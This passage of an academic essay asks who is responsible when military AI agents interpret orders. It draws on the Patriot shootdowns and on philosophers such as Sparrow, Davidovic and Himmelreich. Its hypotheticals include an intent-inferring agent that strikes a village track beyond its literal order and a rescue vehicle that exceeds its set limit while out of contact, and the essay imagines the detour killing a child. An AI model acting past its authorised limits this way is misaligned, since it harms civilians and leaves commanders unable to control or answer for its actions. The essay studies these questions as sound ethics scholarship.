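The US Army's Patriot air-defence system offers a historical test of this argument, because it followed fixed rules and did not infer anyone's purpose. Its radar tracked airborne objects, and its software classified them by flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode it fired only if an operator authorised the shot, and in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for over 35 years, thought this logic unsuitable for crowded airspace, where misidentification is far more likely.

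The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq in 30 days in 2003, compared with nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in that period, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery he mistook for an enemy one, causing no casualties.

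Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent the aircraft an identification request but got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

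The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement. The descending Tornado met the criteria that programmers had entered for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. Somebody had therefore decided what would count as an enemy missile long before this crew saw the symbol. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They also lacked some identification codes, and their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

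The published summary lists eight contributory factors and names no one as responsible. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that no one had been charged or disciplined. The U.S. Army (2004) expressed regret for the deaths and listed changes to hardware, software and procedures.

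Fixed rules helped the investigators find the criteria, see that the Tornado met them and say what they should have been. This provided accountability in the sense of a good explanation, but it did not lead to anyone who was clearly to blame, because knowledge and control lay with different people. As *Machine Failing* recounts, testers had already identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected it nor included it in operators' training. Hawley had warned about reliance on the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. The crew had one minute to decide, based on a symbol on a screen.

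After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby. This let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley reports that the tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

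The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings differently. It says that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, that their reports reinforced one another's confidence, and that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. A spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley, however, writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, though he does not say what became of the recommendation. The board faulted the director for failing to abort the missile after launch, a criticism Hawley considered hindsight.

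If Hawley's version is right, the F/A-18 is the harder case for the instrument argument. The machine did what the order meant under its current settings, so the order-giver's words recorded a decision to fire that he never made. A defender of the argument can still say that the rule was fixed and knowable, so an officer who changes the launchers' status should know what will follow. That is fair if the Army had taught him the rule well enough for him to remember it under pressure. Hawley thought it had not, because training before the war was too short for so complex a system and relied on what the Army's own board called "rote drills".

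## The case that inferring intent widens the responsibility gap

The Army could have taught its officers the Patriot missile system's fixed rules more thoroughly. An agent that infers intent has no such rules for its commander to learn, because it works out what an order requires only after receiving it. Critics argue that holding the commander responsible would make him answer for a decision he did not make, and that nobody else can answer for it either.

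### Choosing targets and deserving blame

The argument is older than language models. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an armed aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The AI identifies the soldiers correctly and has reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asked whom a court should try when an AI does it.

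Programmers are at fault if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander looks like a better candidate. Armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land off target, because the officers accepted that risk when they fired. Sparrow thought this fair for a weapon that is merely unreliable. But when a weapon chooses its own targets, its orders only influence what it attacks. The more it chooses for itself, the greater the risk that an officer will be punished for decisions he did not control, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame him.

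The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow held that punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would move people to sympathy if the offender turned out to be innocent. Scrapping a drone causes no such suffering, so by his standard it does not punish the machine.

He thought this mattered because a war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. The enemy is owed at least that much respect, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. An army can always hold the commander responsible, but it then treats its own officer unjustly. Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Consent would remove much of the unfairness and tell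 the relatives who is responsible, but it wouldn't explain why the machine chose those people.

With his aircraft example, Sparrow had in mind machines that act on ends of their own, whereas the agent on the north road is designed to serve the commander's ends by inferring his intent. That design gave the commander no more control over the strike on the village track, though the strike may seem more closely tied to him because the agent was trying to do what he wanted. His order was compatible with striking the track, holding fire or blocking the road, and the agent chose to strike because of its theory about reinforcements.

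### Four features and a shift of authority

Davidovic reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a machine that has its own ends. She starts from four features that make language-model agents attractive to armed forces: initiative (including choosing when to ask a human), interpretation, goal-orientedness (splitting a goal into sub-goals and reordering them) and dynamic memory. The agent on the north road uses all four.

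Davidovic argues that these features move "normative and epistemic authority" from people to the machine. Normative authority, in her sense, is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally, and epistemic authority is the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices. An agent with initiative takes over some of both because it judges when the evidence is good enough to proceed. When it interprets, it forms beliefs that a human would otherwise have formed, and people cannot easily follow how it does so. When it breaks a goal into smaller tasks, it reshapes the intentions of its commander and even of its developer. Its memory also affects how it does all this, so it may respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer, who then cannot tell whether the agent knew something more or made a mistake.

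People want human judgment in the use of force for different reasons, including safety, dignity and the ability to assign responsibility, and the diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons at the UN have not agreed on what it requires. Davidovic proposes a minimum that she thinks everyone should accept, which is that human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of an outcome. She means explanation in the everyday sense, the factors people would mention first if asked why something happened. It isn't enough that the outcome would not have occurred without something a human did.

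Her main example is data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors and other sources into one picture. That picture often explains why a force struck one target and not another. If an agent assembled it, human judgment is no longer part of the main explanation, and the test fails. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal settings, now or in the foreseeable future. But she considers a ban unrealistic, and advises governments to stop relying on human judgment as the central safeguard where it has little effect.

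### From fusing data to reading an order

The argument about data fusion needs some adapting to fit the north road case. In data fusion, the agent prepares a picture of the situation and an officer then decides what to do about it, whereas on the north road the commander first writes the order and the agent does the rest.

Part of the argument applies directly here, because goal-orientedness concerns orders. Davidovic says that what happens on a battlefield depends mainly on the intentions behind the operation and the data about targets, and she expects agents to process both.

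Her test also gives different results for the two designs. If an investigator asks why the intent-inferring agent struck the village track, a full answer includes the commander's order, because no drone would have been there without it. But the answer should start with the agent's inference that the order was meant to delay reinforcements, an inference no human made. If the investigator asks why the literal agent struck the trucks, the answer should start with the commander's order, however poorly judged, to stop enemy vehicles on that road.

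The literal design passes only half the test, however. Davidovic also requires human judgment to be part of the justification. The order explains the passengers' deaths but does not justify them, because nobody had weighed the lives of civilians against the value of stopping the column.

The argument is much stronger against an agent that supplies a missing purpose than against one that works out how to achieve a stated purpose. If the commander had written "delay enemy reinforcements, whatever route they take", his own judgment would largely explain a strike on the track, even though the agent found the track itself.

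Executing orders literally would not solve the problem that worries Davidovic most. A literal agent might receive its list of enemy vehicles from a language model that had combined radar tracks, intercepted calls and patrol reports. The agent would follow the commander's words exactly, but the language model would have determined which vehicles they applied to.

### Human judgment before, during and after

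One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise judgment earlier, when they develop and test the agent. She agrees that humans need not make every decision, but argues that their judgment can be so far removed from an outcome that it no longer explains it. When an agent generates its own sub-goals and revises them from memory, the developer's and commander's intentions are too remote to explain the outcome, even together. She acknowledges that how far is too far is one of the most important questions in the debate, but she gives no way to measure it.

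The time between a human decision and the machine's action cannot be the whole explanation. In Devitt's advance control directive, a commander decides beforehand what a machine may do in each scenario. The directive might be months old when the machine acts, but it would still record a human decision about that kind of case. Testers who approve an agent because it generally reads orders well are instead making a decision about the agent's reliability. That decision helps explain why the agent was in service that night, but it has very little to do with the village.

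Davidovic takes more seriously the objection that humans could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that the agent processes too much, too quickly, for anyone to follow. Any monitor would have to be another AI system with its own interpretations, and the humans in charge would be judging whether the monitor worked rather than whether the target was right. She leaves open whether this kind of supervision could be enough.

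This reply is stronger for data fusion than for orders. Nobody can check hundreds of sensor feeds in real time, but an agent's interpretation of a one-line order may fit in a sentence, and a commander could correct it in seconds. He could not easily check every revision the agent makes overnight, however. Supervision therefore restores his judgment only while the interpretation stays the same, or if the agent has to stop whenever the interpretation changes.

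Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that as systems become more autonomous, human authority moves back towards design and authorisation and spreads across designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear to whom an action should be attributed. The system that shaped a decision may also supply the data on its effects, so supervisors have to infer the results instead of observing them. In the north road example, the commander might read "bypass closed" on his screen hours before he heard that anyone lived beside the bypass.

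The remaining objection is that in most systems a human still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares a human who approves a strike on evidence selected by an agent to a prosecutor misled by a police officer. The officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. On this account, the officer's omission explains the charge better than the prosecutor's decision to file it does. Sparrow noticed the same problem in 2007 with fighter pilots who would fire at icons that a computer had already labelled friend or foe.

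The comparison shows how someone other than the person who signs a decision can effectively make it, but it doesn't describe a responsibility gap, because the police officer is plainly to blame. To show that there is a gap, Davidovic also needs Sparrow's claim that nobody can blame or punish a machine in the officer's place. The prosecutor also had no reason to distrust the officer, whereas a commander who knows that an agent selects his evidence has some reason to ask what it left out.

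Some writers reject this description of the problem. *Asymmetric Communication (2026)* treats so-called agentic AI as human agency delegated through software, and warns that talk of autonomous agents hides the institutions behind them: "Accountability, by contrast, does not migrate." That may well be right, but if the power to choose moves to the machine while accountability stays with the commander, he is accountable for choices he did not make, which Sparrow called unfair.

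### The lieutenant who reads between the lines

A harder objection is that human subordinates also reinterpret orders. A lieutenant on the north road might remember a truck on the village track, decide that his commander wanted to delay reinforcements, and strike the track without calling anyone. Under mission command, officers are expected to use this kind of initiative, and the commander's judgment would explain the lieutenant's strike no better than it explains the agent's. If reinterpretation alone produced responsibility gaps, armies would have had them since the nineteenth century. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) likens an autonomous weapon to a subordinate soldier in this respect, and sees good reason to hold commanders responsible for what their soldiers do.

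The reply is that a court or an inquiry can make the lieutenant answer. Himmelreich's own definition of a responsibility gap helps show why this matters. A gap exists when something that can decide and act, but cannot bear moral responsibility, does a thing for which no one is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would have been. He denies that autonomous weapons meet this definition, because he thinks the commander remains responsible. But the definition still relies on a comparison with a human, who in this case is the lieutenant.

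In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman describes a real case in which blame fell on both a soldier and his superiors. Steven Green, an American serving in Iraq, took part in the murder of a family of four and received a life sentence. He had earlier told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his unit had kept him on duty. Schieman argues that the superiors' blame is largely independent of Green's, because they might have been negligent even if he had killed nobody. He takes this as evidence that armies already know how to hold commanders responsible for a dangerous subordinate, human or machine.

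The case can also support the other side. If a machine had done the killing, the superiors would deserve the same blame they deserve now, but nobody would bear Green's. Schieman expects the people who design, authorise and command such machines to carry heavier burdens of foresight and competence. But those burdens would only make them responsible for their own failures, and there may have been no such failures on the north road.

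A misread order raises subtler questions than a murder does. An inquiry could ask the lieutenant what he noticed about the village, whether he thought of the people in it, and why he did not call. It might find that he was reckless, or that he made a reasonable mistake under pressure. Either finding would establish his responsibility for the deaths. An agent could generate answers to the same questions, but it would have nothing at stake in them.

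Knowing that he may have to answer for his actions also gives a lieutenant a reason to radio for clarification before he acts. *Agents of Chaos (2026)* reports that language-model agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners, even though the people around them, and often the agents themselves, treat the owner as responsible.

Child soldiers are a useful test of the reply because they are human subordinates who make choices but cannot fully answer for them. Sparrow used them to illustrate a position between tool and moral agent, where he expected autonomous weapons to remain. He thought that when child armies kill civilians, no one is in control and no one is responsible. Many people would blame the commander who armed the children. That reaction seems right, but it places the fault in the decision to use children at all, whatever their orders and however they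 understood them. Applied to the north road, the same reasoning would count against deploying an agent that cannot answer for the discretion it exercises, but it would not make the commander responsible for how that agent interpreted the order.

Reinterpreting orders therefore widens the gap only if the agent cannot answer for its decisions. A literal agent cannot answer for anything either, but it makes fewer decisions that anyone would want it to answer for.

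### When surprise is the advantage

Engineers might try to close the gap by making agents more predictable. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, gives a reason to doubt that armed forces would want this. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the commentators. The program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Fan Hui, a professional judging the match, thought it was a bad move, but later commentary treated it as the move that won the game.

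Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects it from AI systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Such a system might propose sending a tank into a town where standard practice calls for infantry on foot. It may have calculated that few enemy infantry are nearby and that only a tank can reach the far side before the enemy finishes digging in, but the commander may not see those calculations. If she refuses, she can defend her decision by accepted military principles but may give up a decisive advantage. If she agrees, she risks her soldiers' lives on a plan that looks wrong to her.

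Simpson argues that this changes who is to blame when such a plan fails. The commander cannot judge the plan on its merits, because it conflicts with the principles she would use to judge it. She can rely only on the system's general record, which the people who tested and approved the system are mainly responsible for establishing. As long as she follows the guidance on using the system, she is not to blame for the result, and any blame most likely falls on the institutions that authorise and regulate it. He extends this to recommendations she would have thought of herself, and adds that she would also lose her claim to praise.

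Simpson does not see this as a reason to reject such systems. He holds that some person or institution is always responsible for what they do, even when nobody deserves blame. But on his account, the gap in blame is hard to close through better engineering, because an army that buys an agent to make moves its commanders would never have ordered is buying the unpredictability that excuses them. Closing the village track could have been a brilliant move, but if the commander had been able to foresee it, he could have put it in the order.

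Unlike the agent in the north road example, though, AlphaGo never had to work out what its makers meant by winning, so it surprised people only in how it pursued a fixed goal. An agent that infers intent can also surprise its commander about the goal itself. An army could accept surprising methods without surprising goals by requiring commanders to state the purpose of every order and forbidding the agent to replace that purpose. Commanders would still need to word the purpose carefully. Simpson notes that AlphaGo's designers had it maximise the chance of winning, regardless of the margin, and a choice like that would matter far more outside a game. His examples of unpredictable brilliance come from games and simulated air combat, where a clear score defines success in a way that a one-line order does not.

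### Which gaps widen on the north road

So far, "the gap" has mostly meant a gap in blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has focused too much on blame. They call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for presenting the gap as new and intractable, and point out that large bureaucracies and companies already produced harms for which no single person was to blame. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Intent inference does not affect all four in the same way.

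A gap in *culpability*, or blameworthiness, is possible under both designs, since even a careful commander could have sent the literal order. But he has a further excuse if the agent infers intent. To issue a literal order responsibly, he had to ask who might be on the north road before six o'clock. To foresee the strike on the track, he would also have had to guess what purpose the agent would infer from his order and what it might do to achieve that purpose.

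The commander's excuse weakens if he knew the agent might act this way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that goes on to kill civilians unlawfully. How much the gap widens therefore depends on what the army told him about the agent. An officer who believed it would stay on the road has a much better excuse than one who had watched it leave the road in exercises.

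The gap in *moral accountability*, the everyday duty to explain oneself to other people, probably widens the most. After the literal strike, the commander can tell the passengers' families what he ordered and why, and admit that he never thought of refugees. That is a terrible explanation, but he knows it is true. He can tell the residents' families why he wanted the road closed, but he can only pass on the agent's account of the strike that killed their relatives, and he may not be able to tell whether that account is true. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software (2025)* uses the term "proxy gap" for cases like this, in which a generative system represents a person but has enough autonomy to weaken that person's knowledge and control.

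*Public accountability* is the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a body that can question and judge them, such as a parliament. Literal execution already leaves a serious gap here, because it moves discretion out of public view. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar shift in public agencies, where software replaced the discretion of individual case workers with that of programmers and data analysts, many of them in private companies. An integrator who decides what "enemy vehicle" will mean in every future order gains power in the same way. Intent inference makes an inquiry's work harder, because it leaves investigators no fixed criteria like those that the British inquiry found in Patriot.

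*Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared values. A gap arises when people do not recognise that duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Both designs can produce this gap. The Patriot crews had too little training to use a rule-based system well, and an engineer who trains a general-purpose language model may never consider that it could one day interpret a strike order. The commander may put less thought into his order if he trusts the agent to understand him. But if he has seen it surprise other officers, he may spell out his purpose, rule out the village and stay near the radio.

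## The case that the commander still answers when the machine interprets

An army can hold a commander responsible for sending a lieutenant without having to predict what the lieutenant will do. The commander chose the lieutenant, gave him the task and decided how much freedom to allow him. Some officers and philosophers reason the same way about machines. They can accept that the agent's inference explains the strike on the village track more than the commander's order does, but in their view the commander still answers for the strike because he decided to rely on the agent's inferences.

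### Delegation as the commander's own act

Under the instrument argument, the commander is responsible because a literal agent adds nothing to his decision. The delegation argument applies even if the agent adds a great deal, because it is based on the commander's earlier decision to give the agent the order. He may let others exercise some of his authority over the use of force, but he uses that authority himself when he gives an order to an agent that will interpret it. He could have picked a different agent, written a clearer order or kept the task for himself.

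In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command anyway. Filler explains that the Navy removes leaders who have not built an organisation that acts responsibly without constant supervision, though it doesn't punish them for every failure. Similarly, a commander who lets an autonomous system attack certain kinds of target within set limits has delegated the execution but is still responsible. He has to use his judgment beforehand, when he sets the limits and authorises the system.

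Filler also rejects the excuse that the machine surprised everyone. He argues that commanders must not use a system in a setting where people cannot reliably understand how it will behave, and that those who authorise it anyway are culpable. The commander on the north road therefore either understood the agent well enough to answer for it or was wrong to send it. That standard is fair to an officer who had time to study the agent and the standing to refuse it, but less fair to a junior officer who received it a week ago and was ordered to close the road by midnight.

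Filler's account is also clearest when the system stays within its limits, but on the north road the agent had to interpret those limits as well. Filler would probably blame the commander for that too, because he expects commanders who use AI to state their intent more precisely than ever. He warns that vague intent turns technology into an excuse.

Nichols makes the same case from a practical standpoint, writing, "I do not use agents. I command them." Agents cannot answer for their failures, so the commander who fielded them also bears the share of responsibility that would fall on a human subordinate, even for tasks that no human wrote. Nichols wants to make sure that "no human can hide behind what their agents did".

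Nichols attaches two conditions that narrow the argument considerably. First, the commander must control the model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An agent that runs on a company's servers is partly under the company's control, and its commander is less able to inspect it, retrain it or trust it. Second, armies should start with intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force". He does not yet recommend that commanders use agents that kill people, like the one on the north road.

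### Meaningful human command and the blocked track

Hepworth and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general model. They think the demand for meaningful human control is too restrictive, because it expects a person to watch a machine and be able to step in. This requires a constant radio link, which the enemy can jam in battle, and such close supervision defeats much of the purpose of autonomy. They propose *meaningful human command* instead. The commander states an intent, sets limits and accepts certain risks, and the machine acts independently within them. Devitt had used the term earlier for her directives, which specify a machine's actions scenario by scenario, whereas Hepworth and colleagues base it on mission command. They also expect robots to hold the equivalent of a rank, to show what each is fit to do.

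They illustrate the model with an invented rescue. An attack has left a soldier unconscious and in need of urgent surgery, and missiles make air evacuation too dangerous. The commander gives an AI-controlled, uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to get the soldier to a surgeon. It offers her three routes: a fast one across open ground, a partly hidden one under trees, and a steep, well-hidden one that could drain its power. She chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify her with a recommendation. It repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints back to her and sets off.

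The track is dustier than expected, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3%, and the commander agrees when the vehicle tells her. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle sends a message, but receives a warning that it failed. The vehicle sends a second message reporting that it is in a communications dead zone and is going ahead, then takes the detour. Partway through, the commander receives the notification. She notes that the vehicle has exceeded its limit for the sake of the larger mission, and approves. The vehicle delivers the soldier to the field hospital.

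Hepworth and colleagues see this as the initiative that commanders would expect from a human team. But the order can be read in two ways. It requires the vehicle to notify the commander, which it tried to do, and doesn't mention waiting for a reply. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless treat the 5% as a limit on what the vehicle may do without permission, and describe the detour as originally unapproved. On that reading, an agent that followed the order literally would have waited at the tree with a wounded man until the radio worked.

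### If the detour had killed someone

Suppose the soldier had died on the way because of the extra time. The commander would have to explain to his family why she sent him with a machine and why she chose the slower route. She could do so, because aircraft could not reach him, a human escort would have taken more soldiers out of the fight, and the open route would have exposed him and the rest of the unit. She did not choose the detour, but with the track blocked it was probably the best way to carry out her decision.

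Responsibility for a death outside the mission is harder to assign. Suppose the detour led past a farm, where the vehicle ran over a child before the commander knew it had left the route. The vehicle had gone past a limit she had set. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, locates one kind of gap in the difference between what a weapon did and what its commander authorised. The greater that difference, the less fair it seems to hold the commander responsible.

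Under the delegation argument, the commander is responsible for relying on a vehicle that could exceed the limit. How convincing this is depends on whether she knew what the vehicle would do if it lost contact, which the order did not mention. When that happened, the vehicle switched to what Hepworth and colleagues call a failsafe mode, with a higher level of autonomy. Engineers must have designed it to act more freely in a dead zone, and officials certified it for such missions months earlier. If she learned this in training, she accepted it along with the vehicle. If nobody told her, she reasonably believed that 5% was a firm limit, and the people who designed and approved the failsafe mode are more responsible than she is.

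Hepworth and colleagues deny that such cases leave a gap, because people make decisions at every stage up to a system's deployment. They also want to use shared controls and norms to hold the whole military unit accountable, instead of relying on one person's ability to intervene. This makes it likely that somebody will answer for the child, but weakens the claim that the commander will. The parents might receive a letter from the unit without learning who decided that a vehicle out of contact should keep going.

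### Approving it afterwards

In the vignette, the commander approved the detour while the vehicle was still on it. From then on the detour was her decision, since she knew about it and could have ordered the vehicle to stop. It is less clear whether her approval could also cover the part the vehicle had already completed.

The commander's later approval can't change her blame for the child's death, because that depends on what she knew and controlled when it happened. In commerce, later approval can have this effect. If a shop manager orders more stock than the owner allows, the owner can adopt the contract once he knows the facts, and the law will generally treat it as his from the start. But a contract settles what people owe each other, which they can change by agreement.

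Approval would also be a poor test of whose act the detour was, because commanders tend to approve of things that went well. She might not have sent the same reply if she had known about the child. If approving the detour could make it hers, refusing to approve it would presumably make it someone else's, and she would have the strongest reason to refuse after the worst outcomes. The delegation argument therefore has to make her responsible from the moment she sends the vehicle, whether or not she later approves of what it does.

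Approval can still make a commander answerable for harm without making her guilty of it, provided she knows what she is taking responsibility for. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes by taking responsibility for it, even after the event, much as they can give permission by consenting. A commander who told the parents that she would answer for what the vehicle did would give them someone entitled to hear their questions and obliged to reply. If the commander on the north road reads "bypass closed" at dawn and replies "good", he has approved the closure but has not taken responsibility for the deaths of villagers he has not heard about.

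### Philosophers who deny the gap

Himmelreich makes the delegation argument precise. He accepts that responsibility requires control, but thinks his opponents look for control over the wrong thing. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if he gave it, and in none of them if he did not. The commander on the north road fails this test for the strike on the village track, because the agent might have held its fire or blocked the road if given the same order on a similar night. But he does control whether an agent that may strike something goes out, because without his order it would strike nothing.

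Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and he thinks control over it is enough to make the commander answerable for the risk. He imagines a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. A commander can also be answerable without bad intentions. If a mountain-rescue commander sends rangers to an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die, she may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to answer for taking the risk.

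This is a good reply to the claim that the commander controlled nothing. It also implies that he has more to justify as the agent's discretion grows. When the agent executes an order literally, the commander takes a risk on which vehicles will use one road before six o'clock. When it infers his intent, the risk extends to every act that some plausible reading of his order might support.

Whether the commander is to blame for the gamble depends on what he could foresee, and the argument is weaker on this point. Himmelreich points out that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, but knowing this would not have led the commander to guard against a strike away from the road. Himmelreich also leaves open how unlikely an outcome must be before it falls outside the risk a commander accepted.

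In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further and argues that a person is answerable for a harm if he caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if he did everything the duty required. Kiener's example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the parents if he said it had nothing to do with him. They can demand that he acknowledge his part, describe the care he took and assure them that he meant no harm.

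Kiener's argument comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today as planned has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. In the same way, the driver's duty to keep the child safe becomes a duty to answer to the child's parents.

By this standard, the commander owes the passengers' and residents' families an answer, because his order helped cause both sets of deaths and he had a duty to guard against them. The agent's design makes no difference. He also doesn't have to explain how the agent reached its conclusion, since for Kiener answering is mainly about one's own conduct and regard for others. This removes part of the worry that a commander can only repeat the agent's account of the strike. But a family that wants to know why the drones came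 to their village may feel that an honest "I did my best" tells them very little.

Kiener's standard also makes many other people answerable. For a fatal accident with a self-driving vehicle, he lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among those who played a part. He sees an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and thinks the difficulty is handling it in practice. If twenty people each owe the villagers a short answer, each may sincerely say that the others are responsible too.

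In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard also denies that the gap exists. He argues that responsibility takes several forms, so people can still demand an answer or a change of behaviour from someone whom it would be unfair to blame. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard rejects the idea of a machine that makes real decisions without being responsible for them. He argues that either the machine is a genuine agent, and therefore responsible, or its apparent choices are really those of the people who designed and programmed it.

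Robillard's view fits an agent that follows orders literally, since somebody decided what "enemy vehicle" would mean. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody at the developer considered whether to close a track near a village. Even if he is right, his argument supports holding the makers responsible, not the commander. Philosophers who agree that there is no responsibility gap can therefore still disagree about who is responsible. Among these philosophers, Himmelreich argues most directly for the commander. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke assigns responsibility to the whole chain of command, which already divides it between levels and limits how freely each may act. Some lawyers take a related approach. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, for example, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) discuss adapting the rules on commanders'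 liability for their subordinates.

### A subordinate that cannot trust or take blame

The comparison with a human subordinate leaves out two things that make it reasonable to hold commanders responsible for what their subordinates do. One is mutual trust, which Australian doctrine describes as the result of shared confidence across an organisation. A commander who has trained with a lieutenant for a year knows roughly how he will read an order. The lieutenant can admit confusion or a mistake if he trusts the commander to treat him fairly.

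Hepworth and colleagues compare their assessment with one from 2020 by Robert Bunker, who asked which principles of mission command machines could meet. Bunker gave a mixed answer for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues answer yes for all four, with qualifications for two, but like Bunker they answer no for mutual trust. They suggest that one-way confidence, in which humans rely on the machine within defined limits, may be enough for their rescue mission if the vehicle is reliable and humans keep oversight.

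It is easy for a commander to place too much confidence in an agent's interpretation of orders. In one example, a supply vehicle keeps following a platoon sergeant around. Soldiers could easily take this for affection and treat the vehicle like the platoon's dog, when a quirk in its training has made it favour a familiar beacon. A commander who similarly mistakes a run of well-interpreted orders for shared understanding will rely on the agent in situations where it has never been tried. She needs a record of how it interprets unusual orders, which would have to come mostly from testers and exercises.

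The other missing element is a subordinate who can take his share of the blame. Nichols gives that share to the commander. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* explains why this can be unfair. For example, a drone clearing a room might decide in a split second that a person inside is a combatant and kill him before anyone on the team could check the judgment. The article therefore argues for placing more of the burden on institutions. Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, makes a similar point in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He writes that the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision" when an agent finishes acting before anyone can review it.

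Psychologists have some evidence on whether people assign the missing share of responsibility to the commander. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether he had sent a human pilot or an autonomous weapon. Americans and Germans held him more responsible if he had sent the weapon. But in all three countries, participants held the commander less responsible than a human pilot who did the killing. They were also fairly willing to hold the weapon responsible.

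Commanders may not feel the missing share of responsibility either. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who gave painful shocks, and a victim. The researchers treated a shorter perceived interval between the action and the shock as a sign of a stronger feeling of having caused it. By this measure, commanders felt less that they had caused the shock when they ordered it than when they gave it themselves, and agents felt this less when they obeyed than when they chose freely.

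Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, use these experiments to test whether commanders could answer for AI systems as they do for human subordinates. They find the idea plausible in theory but see two practical problems. The commander seems to take on responsibility for deploying the machine, but some of the responsibility for what it did falls on nobody. Superiors may also prefer to delegate to machines if that makes it easier to escape blame. Still, they do not reject the idea. Armies hold commanders responsible for human subordinates whether or not the commanders feel responsible, partly to make them supervise properly.

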